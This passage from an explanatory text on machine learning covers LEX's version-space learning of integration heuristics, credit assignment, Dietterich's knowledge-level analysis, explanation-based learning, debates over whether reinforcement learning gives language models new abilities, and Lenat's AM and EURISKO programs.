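| $x$ and $x^2\,dx$ | Bad | (monomial, trigonometric) | (function, transcendental) | 6 |
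| $2x$ and $e^x\,dx$ | Good | (monomial, transcendental) | (function, transcendental) | 3 |

The first bad example, $u = \cos x$ with $dv = 3x\,dx$, splits G in two. LEX can exclude it by requiring either that $u$ be a polynomial or that $dv$ contain a transcendental function. A single example can't show which condition matters, so LEX keeps both possibilities. The fourth example, $x \cdot x^2$, lets LEX choose between them. Integrating it by parts takes three steps, while multiplying it out to $x^3$ and integrating takes two. The pattern (polynomial, function) would allow the longer method. Narrowing the pattern to (polynomial, transcendental) would prevent this, but the other member of G already covers everything the narrower pattern covers, so LEX drops the narrower pattern.

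The program can use a heuristic before it has finished learning it. When LEX meets $\int 2x e^x\,dx$ after the fourth example, six patterns are left. Three of them lead to $u = 2x$, and none leads to $u = e^x$. LEX used such proportions to estimate how relevant an unfinished heuristic was, so it would try $u = 2x$ first. This gives a short solution, which supplies the fifth example. S now covers the heuristic of integrating $x$ times a transcendental function by parts with $u = x$, which *Machine Learning: Symbol-based*, a set of course slides from Michigan Technological University, gives as an example for LEX.

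If the next problem is $\int x\ln x\,dx$, taking $u = x$ and $dv = \ln x\,dx$ is a mistake, because the result contains the same integral again. Taking $u = \ln x$ solves the problem in three steps. The critic labels the first choice as bad, but all three remaining patterns match it, so LEX has to delete them all. The tree has no type for "trigonometric or exponential", so every type that covers the sin, cos and exp in the good examples also covers ln.

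Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, identify a fundamental difficulty with using a fixed language, which is that the program can't learn a concept the language can't describe. They propose letting the program extend its language, which in the terms of *Models of Learning Systems* means changing the world model.

One wrong label could do the same damage. If the critic had labelled $u = 5x$ with $dv = \sin x\,dx$ as bad, the generalizer would have deleted every pattern that covers it, including the useful ones, and no later example could have brought them back. An empty version space therefore shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the language or an example is at fault. Keeping several pairs of S and G is one possible remedy for noise. Sleeman and colleagues say that LEX had some ability to cope with errors.

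#### How well LEX did

LEX needed an average of 200 steps to solve each of five test problems before training, and 20 after 12 training problems. A tenfold reduction is hard to attribute to luck, even with only five test problems, though the heuristics do not guarantee the shortest solution. Whether LEX gained new knowledge is disputed, because it had the operators it needed from the start.

The method depends on finding at least one solution, which may never happen in a large search space. Sleeman and colleagues suggest starting with easier problems, supplying intermediate goals or giving the program a worked solution, as Pavel Brazdil had done with his algebra program ELM. They also point out that "good" and "bad" may be too coarse. A chess program would benefit from distinguishing moves that lose a pawn from moves that lose the queen. An opponent in a game may also learn from past play,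 so a move that once worked may fail and the program would have to repeat the whole cycle.

### Credit assignment with numbers

LEX gives each step one of two labels. Systems that store their knowledge as numbers can divide the credit more finely, and two methods for this are now standard.

Temporal-difference learning spreads credit over time. Richard Sutton set out the general method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), and Samuel's use of delta was an early form of it. The system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total reward it can expect from situation $s$ onwards. After each step it corrects the old estimate with the help of the new one:

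$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right].$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ again sets how far one case moves the estimate.

Suppose that a game always goes from position A to position B and then to a win worth 1. Let both estimates start at 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. In the first game, A's estimate stays at 0.5 because B's estimate is the same, but B's rises to 0.55 after the win. In the second game, A's estimate rises to 0.505 because B's is now higher. Credit has moved back from the win to B and from B to A, without anyone having to judge either position. But it moves slowly, and the estimates only show which situations tend to come before success. A system that always reaches B through A would have to try another route, as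 LEX did, to find out whether A was necessary.

Backpropagation distributes blame within a neural network, and it became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. The method starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards, calculating for each unit $j$ how much the error would change if that unit's input changed slightly:

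$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k.$$

The sum runs over the units $k$ that receive signals from $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $k$. The function $f$ turns a unit's input $z_j$ into its output, and $f'(z_j)$ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that input. For example, if a unit has sensitivity 0.5 and feeds two units with blame 0.2 and −0.1 through connections of strength 3 and 1, its blame is $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.25$. Training then changes the strength of each connection into the unit in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the unit's blame times the signal the connection carried.

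One backward pass calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to the error, even if there are billions of connections. It can do this because small changes in a connection have small effects, which the method can calculate without running the network again. Most of an agent's actions don't allow this calculation, because the agent opens either the right file or the wrong one, and the website or program it uses supplies no derivatives. Developers can still train the underlying model by rewarding whole runs that succeed, but they can't tell from the reward where a particular run went wrong. To find that out, somebody has to look through the record of what the agent did.

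### Which step made the agent fail?

The record may be long, so developers would like a language model to read it for them. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

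Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model search a record for an error. The model could read the whole record at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly decide which half contained the error. Reading everything at once was better for identifying the agent, and going step by step was better for identifying the step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, were not accurate enough to be useful.

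The two figures differ partly because a system usually has a handful of agents, while a record may have dozens of steps. But a learner needs to know which step went wrong. If an agent searches for the wrong year and then correctly adds up the numbers it finds, a critic that identifies the addition as the mistake has named the right agent but will still recommend a useless change.

The definition of a decisive error describes a controlled experiment, but the models in this test only read the record. In later work from 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues had the model simulate the experiment by inferring the cause of the failure, proposing a minimal correction and predicting how the run would then have gone. This raised accuracy in finding the step with the decisive error from 16.7% to 47.5% on records from automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the harder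 records from hand-built systems. The improvement depends on how well the model can predict what the agents would have done.

*AgenTracer*, by Guibin Zhang and colleagues, describes a method that replays failed runs with corrected steps to see which correction leads to success. It also inserts errors into successful runs, so that the cause of failure is already known. The team used the results to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which did better on Shaokun Zhang's records than far larger general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that part of the difficulty was a lack of suitable training examples. All of these percentages come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so they are better evidence about which methods help than about what current models can do.

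Some difficulties will remain even with stronger models, because replaying an agent's run is less conclusive than solving an integral again. Agents usually make some of their choices at random, so a run may succeed the second time by luck, and an experimenter has to repeat it to find out whether the correction helped. A run may also contain two errors that would each ruin it. Correcting only one still leaves a failure, so no single step meets the definition of a decisive error.

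## Can a system learn without gaining new knowledge?

Training made LEX much faster at solving integrals, but whether it also gave LEX any knowledge depends on what it means for a program to know something. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed an answer in 1981. In 1986, Thomas Dietterich used it to sort learning programs into three classes.

### The knowledge level

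Newell's knowledge level is a way of describing a system by its goals and knowledge alone, ignoring how it computes. It predicts behaviour using the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action, or one such action if there are several.

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, illustrates this with a monkey in a room where bananas hang out of reach. If the monkey wants the bananas and knows that it can push a chair, climb on it and grasp them from there, one can predict that it will push the chair under the bananas and climb up. The prediction is the same whether the monkey works out this plan on the spot or follows a fixed routine.

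An observer can also apply the principle in reverse, watching the monkey and ascribing to it goals and knowledge that would make its behaviour rational. For Newell, knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. More than one ascription may fit, since the monkey could be fetching the bananas for a friend.

These predictions also assume knowledge closure, Dietterich's term for the idea that an agent knows everything that follows from the facts it knows. Under this assumption, a monkey that knows what each step of a plan does also knows what the whole plan does. That seems harmless for the monkey, but it is unrealistic for chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, so anyone who had learned them would already know how to play perfectly.

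Dietterich turns this idealisation into a test in a companion chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. A program lacks a piece of knowledge only if unlimited time and memory wouldn't make it act as if it had that knowledge. Newell's example is a chess program that can't avoid a draw, even on a faster computer, because it doesn't know about repeated positions.

### Dietterich's three cases

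At the knowledge level, LEX has the goal of printing correct solutions and knows the standard operators of integration. Knowledge closure means it already knows how to solve every integral those operators can solve. The heuristics it learns change how soon it finds a solution, but a knowledge-level description doesn't include speed, so it doesn't show this learning.

MRS, a database program that draws logical conclusions, gains knowledge when a user adds facts. If the user tells it that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can answer that Socrates is mortal. It can't say whether Homer is mortal until the user adds that Homer is a man. The program combines new facts with old ones, and we can use logic to predict exactly what it will be able to answer, but few people would call it a learning program.

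AQ11, a program that derives general rules from examples, is harder to describe. Dietterich supposes that it receives three objects:

- a small red square, which is pretty
- a big black circle, which is pretty
- a small black circle, which is not pretty

AQ11 produces the rule that everything big or red is pretty, but this does not follow from the examples. "Everything big or square is pretty" fits them equally well, and the two rules classify a small black square differently. AQ11 searches for very general rules with as few alternatives joined by "or" as possible. Both rules meet that standard, so the details of the search determine which one it produces.

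One could save the knowledge-level description by crediting AQ11 with prior knowledge of every subject it was given, but Dietterich considers this absurd. If AQ11 already knew that either the big or red things or the big or black things are pretty, the third example would rule out the second possibility and the conclusion would follow. But AQ11 also learned to diagnose soybean diseases, so one would have to credit it with prior knowledge of soybeans as well.

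| Program | Does its knowledge grow? | Can deduction from its knowledge account for its behaviour? | Dietterich's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEX | No | Yes | Symbol-level learning |
| MRS | Yes | Yes | Deductive knowledge-level learning |
| AQ11 | Yes | No | Nondeductive knowledge-level learning |

A program's symbol level consists of the data structures and procedures it uses. Symbol-level learning improves how the program computes without adding to its knowledge. By Dietterich's definition, a system has gained knowledge if it can answer every question it could answer before and at least one more, even if some of its old answers have changed.

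Under this classification, a chess grandmaster who has studied for decades knows no more, at the knowledge level, than a beginner who has just read the rules. A program like Samuel's likewise gains no knowledge as it improves. Dietterich finds this "very unsatisfying" and suggests dividing the player in two. One part knows the rules and could in principle search to the end of every game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and this part does gain knowledge. LEX can be divided in the same way, since its heuristics grow while LEX as a whole gains no knowledge. Dietterich's definition therefore requires a stated boundary around the system, just as Mitchell's requires a stated task.

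A second difficulty is that "knowledge" here needs no support from experience. Dietterich imagines a program that generates random strings of bits, interprets each as a logical sentence if possible, and adds it to its beliefs if it contradicts none of them. This program counts as a knowledge-level learner of the third class, although it receives no information from outside. Scott would deny that it learns, because it has no experience to organise.

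### Why the third class resists a theory

Symbol-level learning has a clear ideal, which is to make the program as fast as possible without changing its answers. Dietterich sketches a theory of how to approach this ideal, starting from a naive problem solver with a generator that proposes candidates and a test that accepts or rejects them. Every improvement moves some of the test into the generator, so that the generator stops proposing candidates that are bound to fail.

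For example, a naive program sorts ten numbers by generating all 3,628,800 orderings and testing whether each is ascending. Part of that test requires the smallest number to come first, so if the generator always puts it there, only 362,880 orderings remain. Repeating this change for the rest of the list turns the program into selection sort, a standard method that needs no trial and error.

Dietterich saw no comparable ideal for programs like AQ11. An ideal learner would presumably always believe the most plausible hypothesis given its data, but he knew of no satisfactory account of plausibility. Probability theory was the best tool available, but it requires someone to first choose a vocabulary for describing the possibilities. That choice belongs to the symbol level, which a knowledge-level theory is supposed to ignore. E. M. Gold studied whether a learner will eventually settle on the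 right answer, but his approach doesn't measure how good its current guess is, which is what a user needs to know. Dietterich thought researchers might do best, for the time being, to try different inductive biases (preferences, apart from the data, for one generalization over another) and see which worked in particular subjects.

### Learning that only speeds up reasoning

In the 1980s, much research went into programs that learn by explaining. Explanation-based generalization starts with a theory that already contains the answer in an inconvenient form. The example in Dietterich's companion chapter comes from Mitchell and two colleagues, whose program determines whether it is safe to stack one object on another.

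Suppose the program's theory says that a stack is safe if the upper object weighs less than the lower one, and that weight is volume times density. A trainer presents object $a$, with volume 3 and density 2, and object $b$, with volume 5 and density 4, as a safe pair. The program proves that the pair is safe, since $a$ weighs 6 and $b$ weighs 20. It then checks which facts the proof depended on. Colour and ownership played no part, and the proof would work for any numbers in which the first product is smaller. The program therefore stores a general rule: $x$ can go on $y$ if

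$$V(x)\,D(x) < V(y)\,D(y),$$

where $V$ is volume and $D$ is density. From then on it can check the inequality directly instead of searching for a proof.

AQ11 needs many examples to reach a trustworthy rule, but this program needs only one because the rule follows from its theory. The example only determines which of the theory's many consequences the program stores. By Dietterich's test, the program has gained no new knowledge, since with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before it saw the example.

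Soar, a general problem-solving program by John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, uses a similar method called chunking. When Soar can't select its next step, it sets itself a subgoal. Once it has a result, it traces which of the original facts the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new production rule. For example, if Soar finds that one of two routes is blocked, it can store a rule that rejects that route whenever the same obstacle is present. The next time, Soar can apply the rule immediately, without setting a subgoal.

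Dietterich regarded chunking, too, as only symbol-level learning. In 1990 Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, replied that this holds only if the system already fully believes its theory. Suppose a system believes that dolphins are fish, but can also construct the thought that they are mammals. Someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed that explanation before hearing about Fred, but had no reason to believe it. In the extreme case, a system could generate every possible piece of knowledge while believing none of it, and use examples to select what to believe.

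They demonstrated this in Soar. Given two good objects (one on wheels, one on tracks) and a bad stationary one, it learned that an object had to be mobile to be good. The three examples did not logically imply this, so Soar had gone beyond deduction. The reply shows that chunking can be part of knowledge-level learning. Dietterich's distinction still holds, however, because the evidence for the new belief came from the examples, and Soar generalized from them using rules that the researchers had added to its theory.

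### When a learned rule makes a program slower

A program that stores correct rules can still get worse. Doyle points out that explanation-based generalization might reduce the concept of a cup to statements about millions of individual points in an image. Each statement would be easy to check, but nobody could use the definition.

Steven Minton studied this problem in PRODIGY, a problem solver that learned rules for guiding its search. As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, explain, the total benefit of applying a rule has to outweigh the total cost of checking whether it applies. Minton's measure of a rule's utility is

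$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average matching cost}.$$

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, which happens 5% of the time, and that checking its conditions takes 15 milliseconds every time. Its utility is

$$200 \times 0.05 - 15 = -5 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

The rule is correct and sometimes helps a great deal, but on average it slows the program by 5 milliseconds each time it is considered. It would have to apply more than 7.5% of the time to be worth keeping. A program that never discards rules will go on collecting ones like this, and a hundred of them would slow each decision by half a second, a difficulty called the utility problem.

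PRODIGY used its training problems to estimate how much time each rule saved when it applied, how often it applied and how long it took to match, and then decided which rules were worth having. Minton's 1988 book on the system describes experiments in which PRODIGY learned effective rules for guiding search. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, calls the book an excellent example of empirical research.

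The success did not extend to every kind of problem. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* explains that the method relies on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't have to repeat the same step an indefinite number of times. If clearing a stack of blocks takes one more step for each extra block, the learner may end up with a separate rule for every height. The same analysis predicts that a program called STATIC can sometimes match PRODIGY's performance by transforming the problem definition directly, without training on solved problems. That supports Dietterich's classification, because if a program can get the same speed-up without the experience, the experience can't have supplied missing knowledge.

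### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

A similar dispute now concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. In the disputed version, a base model, meaning a language model that has already learned from text, attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises scores, but the model might be learning to solve new problems or becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

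To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try but $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$ for 256 tries. A model may therefore be capable of solving a problem that it almost always fails.

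Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of the two problems on a test 1% of the time. If the trained model solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other, pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share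 solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) gradually fell.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On an easy benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems that it rarely got right. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers tested only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of tries.

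#### Why a model can't learn from failure alone

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one reason for this pattern. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the method compares it with the group's average $\bar r$:

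$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards (with a tiny number added to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. At a 1% success rate, this happens to about 92% of groups of eight.

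Cai and colleagues tried to solve this by adding some teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, had a teacher write solutions to 20 of them, trained the model on those solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. There were 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem in 256 tries, and the model trained with the new method solved the problem in 226 of them. The totals also imply that in 38 cases the trained model failed a problem that its base model had solved.

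The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so this is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone extends a model's abilities. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low: one model built for reasoning solved none of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on its first try. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to present a complete answer. The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also doesn't show how much its effect varied between models. On one test, it cut one model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% but tripled another's from 12.2% to 36.7%. The increase is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve.

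#### Evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures

Other researchers had already disputed Yue's conclusion in 2025. ProRL argued that longer training makes some problems solvable that the base model can't solve even in a very large number of tries. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, and reported that reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$. But it is hard to know whether a large pretrained model's training text already contained such combinations.

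Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules, such as $ae \to c$ and $bc \to a$, replace strings with single symbols. The network had to reduce a long string to one target symbol, and it received a reward only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right symbol. Its output length was limited, so it could not solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

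The network learned to take shortcuts. For example, it could rewrite $bae$ as $a$ in one step, which combines the two rules above. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could solve problems as hard as these within 16 tries. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could verify that the shortcuts were increasingly often valid. Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied any invalid steps they contained.

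They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. It also correctly used one kind of shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required.

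This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat complete solutions the base model already produces. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this "procedural chunking" and compare it to how chess experts acquire patterns. But it would be symbol-level learning by Dietterich's standard, because every valid shortcut follows from rules the network had already learned. Dietterich was writing about programs with explicit rules, so his classes apply to neural networks only by analogy.

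#### What the base model needs to start with

The assumption of knowledge closure works especially badly for language models. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models on two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 27145 into 71452 and then 01452. An ideal reasoner who knew both operations could combine them. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems that required combining the operations. In all three cases, the model performed each operation perfectly on its own before reinforcement learning began.

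| Examples of combined operations seen beforehand | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With no examples of combinations, the model never produced a correct solution, so there was nothing to reward. A hundred examples were enough for reinforcement learning to start working. A different model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from 0% to 47.6% on pass@1 without any such examples. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once but none of the test problems. A model that scores zero on a test can therefore still have an ability that appears just often enough for training to build on.

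Testing the operations separately can be misleading too. Some of Qu's models had seen the second operation only in combinations. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly within some longer solutions.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) found a similar threshold when models received an all-or-nothing reward for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after about 40 training steps without progress, while another that started at about 0.5% never learned. When the researchers instead gave partial credit for how closely the output resembled the quotation, models could learn behaviour that they had almost never shown before. Such a reward contains much information about the target, so learning from it resembles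 MRS receiving new facts more than LEX getting faster.

Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. The experiments support this, though they use models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The answer also depends on how many tries the model is allowed. A solution with a one-in-100,000 chance per try will almost certainly not appear in 256 tries but almost certainly will in a million. Yue and colleagues note that with unlimited tries, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Almost any language model would therefore know almost everything by Dietterich's test, which allows unlimited computing.

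Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model can recognise the right answer. LEX could recognise a solved integral because it had no integral sign left. A base model that succeeds once in 256 tries also produces 255 wrong answers, and the experimenter's checker picks out the right one. If the checker counts as part of the system, reinforcement learning moves the test into the generator, which is how Dietterich describes symbol-level learning. But if the system is the model alone, the checker's results are new information from outside, and a model that has learned to give the right answer first has gained something new.

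## How can a program discover its own heuristics?

LEX learned when to use operators that its designers had given it. Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without being given problems to solve. It defined concepts, collected examples of them and conjectured how they were related, as he describes in *AM* (1976). It did this well at first and then produced more and more junk, because its heuristics no longer suited the concepts it had reached. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, EURISKO, which was meant to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

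### AM and its agenda

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as sets, union and equality. They did not include numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, such as definition, examples, generalizations and estimated worth, most of them empty. AM also had about 250 heuristics written as production rules. A rule could fill a slot, define a new concept or propose a task, such as finding examples of a concept.

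AM kept the proposed tasks on an agenda, ranked by the reasons its rules had recorded for each. It repeatedly took the top task, ran the relevant rules and added any new tasks they generated. Tasks with better reasons also got more time and memory. Lenat attached each rule to the most general concept it applied to, so that AM wouldn't have to check every rule. When AM worked on compositions of operations, it followed links upwards from "composition" to "operation" and still more general concepts, collecting the rules attached to each.

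One of AM's rules was that if very few examples of a concept turn up, a looser version may be more interesting. AM tested random pairs of objects to see whether they were equal sets, and hardly any were, so it loosened the test in several ways. One version required only that the two collections have the same length. This gave AM a basis for numbers, and it soon defined most of simple arithmetic.

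A trace in Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979) shows how AM discovered prime numbers. AM had defined an operation that lists a number's divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, which here meant numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | What AM found | What AM did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No examples | Conjectured that there are none |
| 1 | Only the number 1 | Conjectured that there are no others |
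| 2 | 24 examples, including 13 | Defined a new concept |
| 3 | 11 examples, including 49, all of them squares | Defined a new concept and marked it for further study |

AM then took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two divisors, and squaring a number with two divisors always seemed to give one with three. (The divisors of 7 are 1 and 7, and those of 49 are 1, 7 and 49.) Because such a regular pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence, AM raised the ratings of both concepts. The person watching then renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

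In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of which mathematicians already knew well. It arrived at multiplication in four ways and conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Lenat's own account, AM discovered no mathematics new to humanity on its own, though it inspired a little.

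AM's apparent intelligence was a poor guide to its performance. When Lenat made it alternate between its best task and a random one, it ran at half speed, but observers no longer thought it behaved like a rational researcher. According to Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), a rule that favoured recently studied topics made AM seem more intelligent but slowed its discoveries.

The same paper explains why AM stalled. When the program studied pairs of primes that differ by 2, it had no heuristics about primes, divisors, multiplication or addition, so it fell back on rules about the union of sets. It started defining useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. It also conjectured that 3, 5, 7 is the only run of three primes spaced 2 apart, but it had no means of finding the reason, which is that one of any three numbers spaced this way is divisible by 3. Lenat added a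 few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and after a productive start AM got stuck there too.

### Heuristics as compiled hindsight

Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning lessons that would have saved time if they had been available earlier. Hindsight is only useful if the future resembles the past, so he explicitly assumes that an action's appropriateness varies continuously with the action and the situation. Under this assumption, an action that worked once should also work in most similar situations, and most similar actions should work in the original situation.

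He regards this as a useful fiction, because appropriateness sometimes changes abruptly. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to test a conjecture in plane geometry. In real analysis it often misleads, because any curve a person draws will be much smoother than the functions the conjecture allows. Trying a list of known counterexamples works better there.

A heuristic therefore has to include the conditions under which its advice is good. "Compose two operations and study the result" applies to any pair of operations, so a program that followed it would produce too many compositions to study. AM's version requires both operations to have high worth and the results of one to overlap heavily with the possible inputs of the other. It also requires some other connection between them, such as an existing conjecture.

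This suggests a way to make new heuristics, which is to take an old one and narrow or widen its conditions or its advice. Two findings made Lenat doubt that this would be easy. The first was the number of possibilities. A typical AM rule had about 20 blanks with some 100 possible entries each, which gives

$$100^{20} = 10^{40}$$

well-formed rules for elementary mathematics alone, almost all of them useless. He also found, with Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe, that fewer than 50 general rules could replace AM's collection, because most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them. "Smack a noisy projector" adds nothing to "smack a malfunctioning device". To be worth keeping, a specific rule needs some new knowledge, such as which side of a particular projector to hit.

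*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of what such knowledge does. A program has three rules for treating spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid, and all three use lime. If the lime runs out, lye can replace it for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because lye also neutralizes acid. Lye is a poor replacement for sulphuric acid spills, where the expert chose lime partly because it forms a compound that won't dissolve and so settles out of the water, which lye doesn't do. A program that stores the reason for each rule can make the substitution only for the two acids where it works.

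### EURISKO: heuristics that work on heuristics

AM stored its heuristics as code in LISP, a language that makes it easy for programs to edit other programs. At first, Lenat let the heuristics edit one another, and the results were terrible. Many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and a random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it.

In EURISKO, which Lenat describes in a 1983 paper of that name, each heuristic is a concept with dozens of slots, as "prime number" is. One slot holds a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, another holds a slower test of whether it really is, and others hold different kinds of action, the rule's worth and its past results. Splitting the rules into slots reduced the typical piece of code from 60 lines to three. Because every slot has a known purpose and format, a change to its contents is much more likely to make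 sense.

EURISKO runs three nested loops. The outer loop chooses a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chooses a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop chooses a heuristic to apply to the task. Each loop ends with a post-mortem that records what happened and the resources it used. Giving each topic a separate agenda stops the program from abandoning a topic as soon as progress slows, which would limit it to superficial discoveries in many fields.

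EURISKO could learn from its mistakes, as it did with a rule called H12. H12 had often been useful, and another heuristic was to generalize whatever had often been useful, so EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" in H12's quick relevance test. The new rule passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another was never to generalize the quick test at all. EURISKO gave each rule some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

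Such successes were rare. In 500 hours on set theory and number theory, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and only 11 were valuable new heuristics. One of these was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if a program will use it even once. EURISKO derived this after finding that factoring took much longer than multiplying. None of its powerful heuristics were specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found the ones that were. EURISKO did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting.

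#### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat chose the game because few people had explored its possibilities and a computer could simulate the battles. He added 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most human players would enter.

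EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted the result, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between these fleets. LEX's critic ran the same kind of controlled experiment on integrals. According to the journalist George Johnson, EURISKO simulated some 10,000 battles.

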